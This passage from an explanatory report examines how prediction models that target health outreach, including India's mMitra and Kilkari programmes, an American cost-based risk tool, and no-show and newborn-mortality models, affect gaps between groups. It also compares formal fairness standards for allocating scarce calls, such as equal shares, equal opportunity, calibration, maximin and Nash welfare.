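The trial in Madhya Pradesh dropped nobody for low listening, so it probably understates how unequal listening is in the national service. Even so, Mohan and colleagues found that the poorest women, women with no schooling and women from scheduled castes and tribes were less likely to hear at least half of the content meant for them. Scheduled castes are groups that Indian law recognises as having suffered caste discrimination.

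The researchers then compared the health behaviour of women who had heard at least half of the content with that of women who had heard less. They illustrate the results with the use of modern contraception. They report the gaps and ratios between groups, which imply roughly these rates of use:

| | Heard less than half | Heard at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 23% | 42% |
| Richest fifth | 60% | 63% |
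| No schooling | 38% | 33% |
| Higher education | 53% | 63% |

The gap between rich and poor was smaller among women who had heard more of the messages than among those who had heard less (21 points against 37), but the gap by education was larger (30 points against 15). Mohan and colleagues conclude that the messages most helped women who were poor but had at least started secondary school, perhaps because some schooling makes it easier to understand the advice and act on it.

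That interpretation may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The trial assigned women to the messages at random, but the women themselves determined how much they heard. A poor woman who hears half of a year's messages probably has a better phone and more support at home than one who doesn't, and she might have used contraception anyway. Contraception was also among the behaviours in the study that differed most between richer and poorer women, while exclusive breastfeeding differed little.

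If schooling does affect how much women gain from the messages, a programme could give women with no schooling twice their share of the calls, raise their listening as much as everyone else's, and still improve their health less. A health worker might make up some of the difference by explaining the messages, which Kilkari's recorded calls could not do. Nobody has tested this in mMitra.

### What nobody can check

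Verma and colleagues could check education and income because ARMMAN records them. It doesn't record caste or religion for mMitra, although NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, specifically warns against AI that discriminates on those grounds. Verma and colleagues present the omission as a privacy safeguard. ARMMAN can't leak or misuse information it doesn't collect, and women may be more willing to enrol if nobody asks about either.

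Leaving out caste and religion means nobody can tell whether SAHELI calls women of different castes or religions at different rates. It also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since both may be linked to things the system does use, such as language, income and schooling. A cluster in which one community is heavily represented could fall below the cut-off without anyone noticing. Only ARMMAN can share the data, so outside auditors depend on it.

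Kilkari has no demographic data, so nobody can check education or income either. According to ARMMAN's *Kilkari* page, it has reached 53 million women and children and has 4.3 million current users. Dasgupta, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Collaborative Bandits with Thompson Sampling for Improved Outreach*, say that this scale rules out collecting such details. Mohan and colleagues add that wealth is difficult to measure and caste is sensitive to ask about.

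Lalan and colleagues proposed a system that would use only listening records to choose which Kilkari subscribers get a visit or a reminder. They suggest that it could reduce inequality by helping low listeners, and cite Mohan and colleagues' finding that the messages can narrow some gaps. But in Mohan's study, the education gap in contraceptive use was wider among women who had heard more of the messages. Without demographic data, nobody could tell whether the new system was reducing inequality or increasing it.

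ARMMAN could audit mMitra without adding caste to its database. Interviewers could ask random samples of enrolled women and called women about their caste, and store the answers separately from anything the model uses. Suppose a group made up 20% of enrolled women but only 15% of those called. About 900 interviews from each list would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the completion rate of the 2024 health survey, that would mean phoning about 3,500 women. Some would decline to answer, and the hardest-to-reach women would be missing again, so the audit would be better at checking the ranking than the rules that exclude women before the ranking.

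## What happened to gaps between groups where other health programmes targeted by prediction?

In two American trials, reminder calls to patients who a model predicted would miss an appointment helped Black patients most, which narrowed a gap in attendance. An older American tool recommended far fewer Black patients for extra care than their illnesses warranted, because it predicted the cost of patients' care. Neither that tool nor the model in the first trial used race as an input, so leaving race out does not determine whether targeting is fair.

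### A tool that ranked patients by cost

Companies usually keep their prediction tools secret, but Obermeyer and colleagues had access to this tool's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, including their age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. By industry estimates, health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

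At the 97th percentile of risk scores, where the hospital put people forward automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and clinic readings also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups, though. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

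Everyone in the study had insurance, so the difference in cost must have had other causes. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or get away from work and children, and that many Black patients have reason to distrust doctors. They also cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

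To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A corrected tool would not reach that share, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance.

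Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but already had 17.7% of the places, about one and a half times their share. The published check on SAHELI made the same kind of comparison, so the American tool would have passed it. Detecting that tool's bias required a separate measure of need.

### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the outcome each model predicted. The table shows the patients and outcomes in each model's top 3%.

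| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The illness model's patients also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so an insurer that only wanted to find expensive patients would still prefer the cost model. But programmes like this one save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and the model that predicts avoidable cost is closer to that aim. Illness, total cost and avoidable cost all measure need, not how much a patient would gain from the extra care.

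Doctors could also enrol patients from below the automatic cut-off, but they did little to correct the tool. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing the same number at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from those bands would have given 26.9%. The doctors' choices therefore closed about a tenth of the difference between random selection and selection by predicted health.

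The manufacturer reran the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues began working unpaid with the manufacturer to build better health measures into a later version. They warned that other companies might not respond the same way.

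Some suppliers have instead removed sensitive inputs. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital trust in England's National Health Service (NHS) that had bought an American model for predicting missed appointments. The supplier had removed sex, ethnicity and other protected characteristics from the model after concerns in the United States about bias. This would not have made the cost tool fairer, because it never used race.

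### How a model can disadvantage a group it cannot see

A misleading label can affect programmes for newborns too. Hello Baby, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania launched in 2020, offers voluntary support to new parents. It chooses which families to offer the most intensive help by using a model that estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home in the first three years. But removal depends on who reports a family and how officials judge it, as well as on how the parents treat the child. If officials are quicker to remove children from some groups, the model will overestimate the danger to those children. Their families would get more offers of help, but the county would also mark more of them as possible risks to their own children.

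Sparse records cause a different problem, because a model has the least data on people who seldom see a doctor or who move between clinics. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, describes Juhn and colleagues' 2022 study of models for children with asthma. Records were missing for 41% of the children from poorer families and 24% of those from better-off families. The models' error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for the rest.

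A model can also be accurate on average but wrong for particular groups. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, on 92,457 patients at public clinics in north Texas. The model predicts who will miss an appointment, and more than 142 health care organisations use it. Across all patients, the number of missed appointments it predicted was 99% of the actual number. The figure was 86% for Black patients and 105% for White patients.

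If those ratios held for individuals, and a Black patient and a White patient each had a 23% chance of missing an appointment, the model would score the Black patient at about 20% and the White patient at about 24%. A clinic that called everyone who scored above 22% would call only the White patient.

The model was also poor at distinguishing patients who missed appointments from those who didn't. Given one of each, it gave the higher score to the patient who missed the appointment 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agovi and colleagues found it modestly useful if clinics called everyone with a score above a cut-off between 20% and 30%, but they warned that some racial and ethnic groups might miss out on calls.

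Even when a list is good, a group can miss out if staff don't follow it. In the 2024 English pilot, clerical staff in nine outpatient services phoned patients predicted to miss appointments. Some avoided patients who didn't speak English as a first language, and one said they assumed somebody else would call. All three observers noticed staff picking names from the list and apparently skipping those that were not obviously British. The supplier had removed ethnicity from the model, but staff could still guess it from a name.

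The calls were often too brief to help. Most staff didn't use the script, which included offers of transport or an interpreter, and some calls lasted only 20 seconds. Many staff and managers didn't know how to book an interpreter. Depending on the service, staff called between 3% and 39% of the patients they could have called. Missed appointments fell significantly in three of the nine services, all of which were also trying other ways to improve attendance.

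Laverty and colleagues did not compare attendance by ethnicity or language, so they can't say whether the pilot widened a gap between these groups. SAHELI leaves less room for this kind of selection because its health workers try to call every woman on the list, though a worker can still cut a call short.

How a programme uses a score also matters. Some clinics use predictions of missed appointments to overbook, giving two patients the same slot because one of them probably won't come. If both come, one has to wait. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) describes an American health system that tried targeting outreach with its supplier's model but refused to use the model for overbooking on grounds of equity. The model's inputs included ethnicity, religion and the patient's type of insurance or payment. Outreach would have given a group with high scores more reminders, while overbooking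 would have given it more crowded appointments.

### Live calls in Cleveland

The clearest evidence of a gap narrowing comes from a randomised trial in adult internal medicine at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, Ohio. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran the trial between January and September 2022. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), a model in the clinic's record system estimated each patient's chance of missing an appointment. From the patients at 15% or above, the researchers randomly chose some to get a phone call from a scheduler as well as the usual automatic reminders. If a patient mentioned something that might stop them coming, the scheduler could offer transport or a remote appointment.

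Flagel reports that 36% of the 2,982 patients who got the usual reminders missed their appointments, compared with 33% of the 2,858 patients assigned to calls (p < 0.01). Among Black patients, the rates were 42% with the usual reminders and 36% in the group assigned to calls (p < 0.001). The calls therefore prevented about one missed appointment for every 33 patients assigned to them, and about one for every 17 Black patients.

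These figures also show roughly what happened to the gap. If s is the share of patients who are Black, then

gap between Black and other patients = (rate for Black patients − rate for all patients) / (1 − s).

If the groups with and without calls had the same racial mix, the calls halved the gap from 6 / (1 − s) points to 3 / (1 − s), where s is the share of patients who were Black. If half the patients were Black, the gap fell from 12 points to 6 and other patients did not benefit. If 30% were Black, it fell from about 8.6 points to 4.3, and other patients gained a little under two points. Because the published rates are whole numbers, the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

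Chance might also account for part of the extra benefit to Black patients. If 40% to 50% of the patients were Black, that benefit was about two standard errors above zero, so it was probably real but could be a good deal smaller than estimated.

Tarabichi explains that automatic reminders don't reach everyone. Many people in Cleveland lack reliable internet access, and patients from minority groups are less likely to use the clinic's online portal but were more likely to answer when a scheduler rang. The calls therefore made up for a weakness in the ordinary service that affected Black patients more. Before using the model, the team had also checked how well its predicted risks matched actual attendance for Black and White patients separately. The same check in the Texas clinics would have shown the model's underestimate for Black patients.

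The trial doesn't show that the model's choice of patients narrowed the gap. Everyone in it had scored 15% or more, and the researchers compared calls with no calls. Calling patients at random, or calling everyone who had missed a previous appointment, might have narrowed it as much. Flagel notes that no study has compared targeted reminders with untargeted ones, so the value of targeting remains unclear. The mMitra trials since 2022 don't settle this either.

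### Automated calls in Pennsylvania

A much larger trial found a similar pattern with recorded calls. Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients*, studied 59,994 patients whom a model had identified as likely to miss an appointment. The trial ran for four weeks in 2024 at Penn Medicine, a university health system in Pennsylvania. Everyone got text reminders, and a randomly chosen group also got an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule.

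The calls cut missed appointments from 11.3% to 9.6% and raised completed appointments from 75.9% to 77.8%. Completed appointments rose most among Black patients, which narrowed an existing gap. Missed appointments fell most among the quarter of patients at highest risk, so ranking by risk would have found the people who gained most, unlike in the student-aid experiment, where the students least likely to file gained little.

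The reason may be that many patients hadn't known they were due at the clinic. When the health system asked 186 patients by text why they had missed an appointment, that was the most common answer, given by 22%. A reminder solves that problem but does much less for someone who has no way of getting to the clinic. In the one English service where Laverty and colleagues could compare risk groups, staff called 53% of high-risk patients and 29% of medium-risk patients. Missed appointments fell from 16.2% to 13.8% in the medium-risk group, but the fall from 32.4% to 30.7% in the high-risk group could easily have been due to chance.

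More intensive help seems to reduce missed appointments more. Flagel summarises a review of trials in which models chose whom to contact. Text messages cut missed appointments by 9%, phone calls by a median of 39%, and patient navigators, who help people find their way through the health system, by 45%. The calls in Cleveland cut them by only about 8% overall and 14% among Black patients.

Automated calls also cost so little that Penn Medicine didn't have to ration them. It used the model mainly to spare low-risk patients an unnecessary call. Health workers' time is scarcer, so a programme like mMitra can narrow one gap by leaving out other women who would have benefited.

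An earlier study, *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments*, compared the years before and after an American practice for teenagers and young adults began making personal calls. The share of appointments missed fell from 31.4% to 27.8% among Black patients and from 28.0% to 26.0% among Hispanic patients, with no significant change among White patients. The study had no control group, so it is weak evidence, but it also suggests that people who miss the most appointments can gain the most from a call.

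### Predicting newborn deaths in Brazil

A model can also identify roughly the right number of disadvantaged people without having been used to help them. *Reducing inequalities using an unbiased machine learning approach to identify births* (Ramos, Caldieraro and colleagues, 2025) linked Brazil's national birth and death records from 2015 to 2017. Of 8.8 million babies, 59,615 died within 28 days, 42,290 of them from causes that Brazilian health officials class as preventable. The researchers trained six kinds of model on 80% of the births and tested them on the rest.

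The 5% of births that the best model ranked as highest risk included 85% of the preventable deaths. A version trained on earlier births and tested on the last seven months of 2017 did about as well, at 86%. Only about one baby in 12 in the top 5% died of a preventable cause, but a health team that could visit one family in 20 would still find most of the babies in danger.

This model used race, unlike the cost tool and the MetroHealth model, and also used the mother's education and marital status. The table compares four disadvantaged groups among the 1.76 million births in the test data. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

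| Mothers | Share of births | Share of the top 5% | Share of preventable deaths | Group's preventable deaths that fell in the top 5% | Same figure for all other mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not White | 63.9% | 70.6% | 70.3% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Little education | 20.2% | 26.7% | 24.5% | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| Under age | 5.0% | 7.6% | 8.3% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| Single | 44.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

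Each group made up a larger share of the babies the model picked than of all births, roughly in line with its share of the deaths. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the model is unbiased because they found no significant difference between each group's share of all preventable deaths and its share of those the model caught (p = 0.22 for mothers with little education).

That test is too weak to settle the matter. It treats the deaths the model caught as a separate sample, although they make up 85% of the deaths they are compared with, so the two shares can differ only slightly. Comparing the share of deaths the model missed in each group is more direct. It missed about 17% of the preventable deaths among babies whose mothers had little education and 14% among other babies. With more than 8,000 deaths in the test data, a difference that large has a p-value of about 0.001. The difference is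 small in practice, about 60 deaths that the model would have caught if it had done equally well for both groups. But it puts less educated mothers at a disadvantage, and the published test did not detect it.

Unmatched death records may be a larger problem. The researchers could link only 79% of the death records to a birth and dropped the others. A baby whose death record had no match would probably still be counted among the births as a survivor. If clerks fill in forms less carefully in poor areas, the model will underestimate the risk to babies there, and testing it on the same records won't reveal the error.

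It is also unclear how useful the ranking would be. Birth weight influenced the predictions most, and the model also relied on scores that staff give a baby's condition one and five minutes after birth, so it can't direct help to women during pregnancy. One baby near the top of the list weighed 1,050 grams and scored 2 out of 10 at one minute, and any midwife would know that such a baby was in danger. The ranking might be more useful to community health teams, which can each be responsible for 2,000 to 3,500 people.

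Nobody has used these predictions to run a programme, so they don't show whether visits would save lives or narrow any gap. The same is true of most work in this field. Razzano reviewed 17 American studies that used machine learning to find social problems, such as hunger or unstable housing, among low-income patients. Only one evaluated help given as a result.

### Why some gaps narrowed

The amount by which outreach lowers a group's rate of bad outcomes is

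share of the group contacted × average effect of a contact.

A gap narrows if a programme helps the worse-off group more, on average. At MetroHealth, the researchers assigned calls at random, so they should have called about the same share of Black patients as of other patients. The gap narrowed because each call did more for Black patients. The calls reached people the automatic reminders had missed, and schedulers could offer a ride or a remote appointment to those who needed one.

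In the English pilot, staff probably called a smaller share of patients with limited English, and each call probably helped those patients less. Suppose that staff called 40% of fluent English speakers and each call cut the chance of a missed appointment by five percentage points, while they called 20% of patients with limited English and each call cut it by two. Missed appointments would fall by 2 points among fluent speakers and 0.4 points among patients with limited English. Both groups would be better off, but the gap between them would widen by 1.6 points.

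The cost tool is harder to classify. With a cut-off at the 97th percentile, it put forward about 4.5% of the Black patients and 2.8% of the White patients. If the extra care helped everyone equally, the tool would have narrowed the gap in health slightly compared with having no programme. A model trained to predict chronic conditions would have put forward about 6.7% and 2.5%, and narrowed the gap more. The audit shows that the tool gave Black patients too few places for their level of illness, but it doesn't show that the programme widened the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra care made anyone healthier, and the similar programme in Camden had no detectable effect on readmissions.

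The choice of label helps explain why the reminder programmes did better. A clinic records a missed appointment the same way whoever misses it, whereas the cost of an illness depends on how much care the patient managed to get. Missed appointments are also what reminders are meant to prevent. But two successful trials are limited evidence, especially as health systems have more reason to publish results that show a gap closing than widening. Neither trial measured whether the patients who kept their appointments became healthier.

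In mMitra, SAHELI seems to have called women with no schooling at about twice the rate of other women. If so, its calls narrowed the gap in listening as long as a call helped women with no schooling more than half as much as it helped other women.

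## What would count as a fair allocation?

A fair allocation could give every group the same share of the calls, give women with the same need the same chance of a call, or do the most for the group with the worst outcomes. These standards usually produce different call lists, so a programme has to choose between them. In the formulas below, staff can call k of N women, and P(A | B) means the probability of A among women for whom B is true.

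### Equal shares of the calls

The simplest standard is that each group gets calls in proportion to its size:

P(call | group 1) = P(call | group 2) = k / N.

In *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Singh, Tambe and Taneja proposed a way to train models that choose which women receive maternal-health calls. It penalises a model when the mix of women it selects differs from the mix of all enrolled women, and the penalty grows with the difference.

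The best argument for equal shares is that anyone with the call list and the size of each group can check them. The check doesn't depend on the programme's estimates of need, which can be as misleading as those of the American cost tool.

Equal shares can send help to people who don't need it. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary diabetes programme with a few blood sugar monitors to lend. One group of patients is good with technology and improves quickly with a monitor. A second group also improves, but needs a monitor for about twice as long. The third dislikes technology but is highly motivated, and its blood sugar falls with or without a monitor. Equal shares would give monitors to the third group and leave too few for the second. They would also rule out the result ARMMAN wanted in mMitra, where women with no schooling got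 about twice their share of SAHELI's calls.

### A minimum chance for every individual

A group can get its fair share of contacts while some of its members never get one. In *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Varakantham (2022) simulated a program that could contact 10 of 100 people each round. When the program chose people by Whittle index, almost half had never been contacted after 1,000 rounds.

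Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, proposed a method called ProbFair, which gives everyone at least a small chance of help in every round. If person i's chance is p(i), then

ℓ ≤ p(i) ≤ u for everyone, and the p(i) add up to k.

The programme sets the floor ℓ and the ceiling u on each person's chance of getting help, and the floor can't be higher than k/N. Within those limits, the method finds the chances that keep people in the good state for as much of the time as possible. A draw using those chances then decides who gets help.

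In the 2021 mMitra pilot, staff made about 225 calls a week to a group of 7,668 women. An even lottery would have given each woman a 2.9% chance of a call each week. Guaranteeing each woman at least a 1% chance each week would use 77 of those calls and leave 148 for the women who would gain most. A woman with only that minimum chance would have a 7% chance of at least one call in seven weeks and a 41% chance in a year.

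Herlihy and colleagues chose to guarantee access because a programme controls whom it contacts but has much less control over what people do afterwards. They add that refusing someone help outright distresses clinicians, and that people have more reason to take part if they have some chance of help.

ProbFair's main weakness is that a person's chance of being called stays the same whatever state she is in. In the earlier example, a call to Asha was worth 1.29 when she had stopped listening and 0.08 when she was still listening, but ProbFair would be equally likely to call her in either week.

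Li and Varakantham's own rule avoids this problem by keeping the ranking and adding a guarantee:

contacts with each person in any L consecutive rounds ≥ η.

Staff follow the ranking unless someone's guaranteed contact is about to be missed, in which case they contact that person instead of the lowest-ranked person due for contact that round. In the simulation, guaranteeing everyone two contacts in every 50 rounds would use an average of four of the 10 contacts in each round. The same guarantee can cover a district or a community instead of a person.

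mMitra couldn't guarantee every woman even one call. About 240,000 women join in a year, and staff can make 52,000 calls. It could still guarantee calls to each district, or give every woman a small chance.

Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that it is hard to know in advance how many contacts to guarantee. They propose a weaker rule, that a programme should never favour one person over another who would gain more in the long run. Their method draws names with a chance proportional to

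e^(c × value of a call),

where a larger c favours the people who gain most more strongly. With c at 2 and one call to give, Asha, Bina and Chitra from the earlier example would have chances of about 81%, 11% and 7%. This spreads the calls out, but nobody has a guaranteed minimum, and with a very large c the draw turns into the ordinary highest-benefit ranking.

### The same chance for the same need

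Equal opportunity compares only the women who would have the bad outcome if nobody called them:

P(call | would drop out, group 1) = P(call | would drop out, group 2).

One standard of fairness is that a model should miss the same share of true cases in every group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed it in 2016 for predictive models in general. The comparison of missed newborn deaths in Brazil tested a model against this standard, and the model did slightly worse for babies whose mothers had little education.

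Equal opportunity directs calls to need better than equal shares does, because a group with more women about to drop out gets more calls. In the earlier example of 300 women, the highest-benefit rule reached 24 of the 93 poorer women who would have dropped out (26%) and 36 of the 72 richer ones (50%), so it falls far short of equal opportunity.

The main objection is that equal opportunity counts every woman who would drop out, whether or not a call could help her. In that example, calling a woman of kind L, who has largely lost touch with the service, counts as much as calling one of the persuadable kind P. Equal opportunity is also hard to check, because the programme has to estimate how many of the women it called would otherwise have dropped out.

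Equal calibration is a standard for the risk score itself. It requires a score to mean the same thing in every group:

P(drops out without a call | score = r, group) = r.

In each group, for example, 30% of the women with a score of 30% should drop out. The Epic model in Texas failed this test because it underestimated missed appointments among Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues judged the American cost tool similarly, by asking whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

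The strongest reason for equal calibration is that a single cut-off treats groups differently if their scores are wrong by different amounts. If scores are well calibrated in each group, a programme can also use them to approximately meet several other standards without collecting new data on outcomes, as *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) shows.

But calibration doesn't make the call list fair. Suppose 20% of the women in one group will drop out and the model can't tell which ones. It can score them all at 20% and be perfectly calibrated. If it can identify women with an 80% risk in another group, those women will get all the calls.

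### Judging a split by its results

Killian and colleagues proposed judging the division of calls by how each group ends up. Their two objectives are

maximin: make the smallest of the group outcomes as large as possible;

Nash welfare: make the product of the group outcomes as large as possible.

One example has two groups and two calls to divide between them. With b calls, the first group's outcome is 2b + 1 and the second group's is 4(b + 1). Without any calls, the first group's outcome is 1 and the second's is 4, and each call raises the second group's outcome by twice as much.

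| Calls to group 1 and group 2 | Outcome of group 1 | Outcome of group 2 | Total | Smaller outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 12 | **13** | 1 | 12 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 3 | **24** |
| 2 and 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | **4** | 20 |

Maximising the total gives both calls to group 2 and widens the gap between the groups from 3 to 11. Maximin gives both to group 1, which then overtakes group 2. Nash welfare gives each group one call because it compares proportional improvements. A first call would triple group 1's outcome but only double group 2's, so group 1 gets the first call. A second call would raise group 1's outcome by only two thirds, so group 2 gets the other call.

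The best argument for maximin is that it never lets gains to better-off people make up for neglecting the worst-off group. But it can use every call on a group that calls barely help. Suppose there are two calls to allocate, and two groups whose outcomes after b calls are 100(b + 1) and 0.01(b + 1), a version of Killian and colleagues' example. Maximin would use both calls to raise the second group from 0.01 to 0.03 and give up the chance to raise the first from 100 to 300. The groups would still be about as unequal as before. In mMitra, such a group might consist mostly of women who can't answer the phone.

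Nash welfare avoids this, because it gives more to a group that is behind only if the group can use the help. It also doesn't depend on the units. If someone measured group 2's outcomes on a scale with numbers ten times as large, Nash welfare would still give each group one call. But this means its allocation may not reflect how far behind a group is. If group 2's outcomes really were a tenth as good, so that it got only 0.4 without calls, Nash welfare would still choose one call each, while maximin would switch both calls to group 2.

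Without an adjustment, Nash welfare also favours small groups. Suppose one group has 100 women and another has 900, and every woman would listen for five weeks without a call and six with one. The totals start at 500 and 4,500 weeks, so an extra week is a bigger proportional gain for the small group. With 100 calls, maximising Nash welfare would mean calling every woman in the small group and nobody in the large one, although all the women are alike. Dividing each total by the size of its group doesn't help, because that changes the product of the totals by the same factor for every allocation.

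Killian and colleagues correct this by copying women in the smaller groups until all the groups are the same size. They then divide the calls and scale each group's calls back to its real size. Bachmat and Livni Navon instead weight each group by its share of the population:

maximise the sum of (group's share of the population) × log(group's average outcome).

In this example, both corrections give 10 calls to the small group and 90 to the large one.

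These methods depend on how each woman would respond to a call, which in practice a model has to predict. *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses decision-focused learning, which trains the model based on how well its predictions support a fair division of calls between groups.

### Choosing how much to favour the worse-off

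Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, describe a formula that includes maximising the total, Nash welfare and maximin as special cases. For n groups with outcomes x(1) to x(n), it is

((x(1)^p + … + x(n)^p) / n)^(1/p).

If p is 1, this is the ordinary average. It becomes Nash welfare as p approaches 0 and maximin as p falls towards minus infinity. In the two-group example, both calls go to group 2 if p is above about 0.58, each group gets one call if p is between about −0.82 and 0.58, and both calls go to group 1 if p is lower.

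Few health workers could say whether their own p is −0.5 or −1, and Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can sometimes lead to a very different allocation. They suggest computing a few allocations so that, for any p, at least one does nearly as well as possible. Staff can then compare how each group fares under each one. In a health-outreach example, three allocations were enough for at least one to achieve 60% or more of the best possible result for any p.

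Another way to favour people who are worse off is to give their gains extra weight:

maximise the sum of w(i) × benefit(i) over the people called.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) uses weights that rise with predicted risk. Each person's weight, w(i), is proportional to e^(α × r(i)), where r(i) is their place in the risk ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. When α is 2, someone three quarters of the way up the ranking counts about 2.7 times as much as someone a quarter of the way up.

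In the example of 300 women, a call to kind P prevented five times as many dropouts as a call to kind L. Kind L is on average a third of the ranking higher than kind P, so the programme would call kind L first only if α were more than about 4.8. At that value, the woman at the top of the ranking would count 125 times as much as the woman at the bottom. Sharma and Wilder found in data from five randomised trials that ranking by benefit usually did better than ranking by risk, even with a strong preference for people at high risk, but only when the benefit could be predicted accurately.

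Extra weight makes the trade-off explicit, so people can object if they think 125 is too much, but somebody has to pick the number. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) estimates the weights that would justify the choice of households in PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families. The same method could show ARMMAN what weights its past choices imply, but those weights would also reflect any mistakes in the choices. Weights based on predicted risk would favour the wrong people if the risk score were biased.

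### When the model knows less about one group

Bachmat and Livni Navon studied what these standards do when a model can identify people at high risk in one group better than in another. They measure a group's result by the share of its members who both would have the bad outcome and get help. Measured this way, maximin and equal opportunity lead to the same allocation under three conditions:

- The bad outcome is equally common in every group.
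- Help is scarce enough that more of it would always reach more people in need, whichever group it went to.
- The programme can adjust the amount of help to each group separately.

If the bad outcome is more common in one group, equal opportunity gives that group more of the outreach than maximin does. In the example of 300 women, 62% of the poorer women and 48% of the richer women would drop out. If staff call the women who would benefit most in each group, equal opportunity gives poorer women about 53 of the 100 calls, while maximin measured this way gives them 48.

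Suppose records predict dropout better in one group of women than in another. Each group has 1,000 women, 200 of whom will drop out, and staff can make 100 calls. In group A, the records identify 100 women who each have an 80% chance of dropping out. In group B, the records don't help predict who will drop out, so every woman has a score of 20%.

| Standard | Calls to A | Calls to B | Would-be dropouts reached in A | Would-be dropouts reached in B | Total reached |
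|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach as many as possible | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Equal shares, and Nash welfare | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Equal opportunity, and maximin | 20 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Equal opportunity and maximin both give most of the calls to group B, where the model is worse at identifying high-risk people, because it takes four calls there to reach as many would-be dropouts as one call in group A. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove more generally that if the bad outcome is equally common in both groups and the model can identify more high-risk people in one group at every high level of risk, both standards give the other group at least as many calls per person.

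The effect is much larger when the bad outcome is rare. Suppose that each group has 100,000 women, 1% of them will drop out, and staff can make 1,000 calls. The model can identify every would-be dropout in group A and none in group B. Without a fairness rule, staff would call the 1,000 women in group A who were about to drop out. Under equal opportunity or maximin, staff would make about 990 of the calls to group B and reach about 10 would-be dropouts in each group. They would leave about 990 women in group A uncalled, knowing that those women were about to drop out.

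Nash welfare would divide the calls equally and reach 505. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that with two equal-sized groups and accurate scores, their version of Nash welfare reaches at least half as many people in need as the best allocation without a fairness rule. In their less extreme simulation, about 23 of every 10,000 people had the condition and 100 could get help. Help reached about 1.6 of the 23 without a fairness rule, 1.3 under Nash welfare and 1.1 under maximin, which gave nearly three quarters of the places to the group the model had less information about.

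They also propose a weaker form of equal opportunity, which they call achievable equal opportunity. It compares the number of people in need whom staff reach in each group with the number they could have reached if that group had got every call:

people in need reached in the group ÷ most the programme could have reached there.

In the rare-outcome example, staff could have reached at most 1,000 would-be dropouts in group A and 10 in group B. Dividing the calls equally reaches half the possible number in each group, or 505 in total. With m groups, this standard always reaches at least 1/m of the best possible total, so the guarantee is much weaker for ten groups than for two.

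A drawback of achievable equal opportunity is that it treats the limits of the model's predictions as fixed. If ARMMAN had poor records for one community, it could meet this standard while reaching hardly any of the women there who were about to drop out. Better records would help both groups, because staff could then find these women in group B without missing as many in group A.

The theory also counts a call as a success whenever it reaches someone who would have had the bad outcome, even if the call changes nothing. A programme could instead count only women who would stay if called and leave otherwise. The mathematics would be the same, but nobody can observe which women those are.

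### Calls, gains or final health

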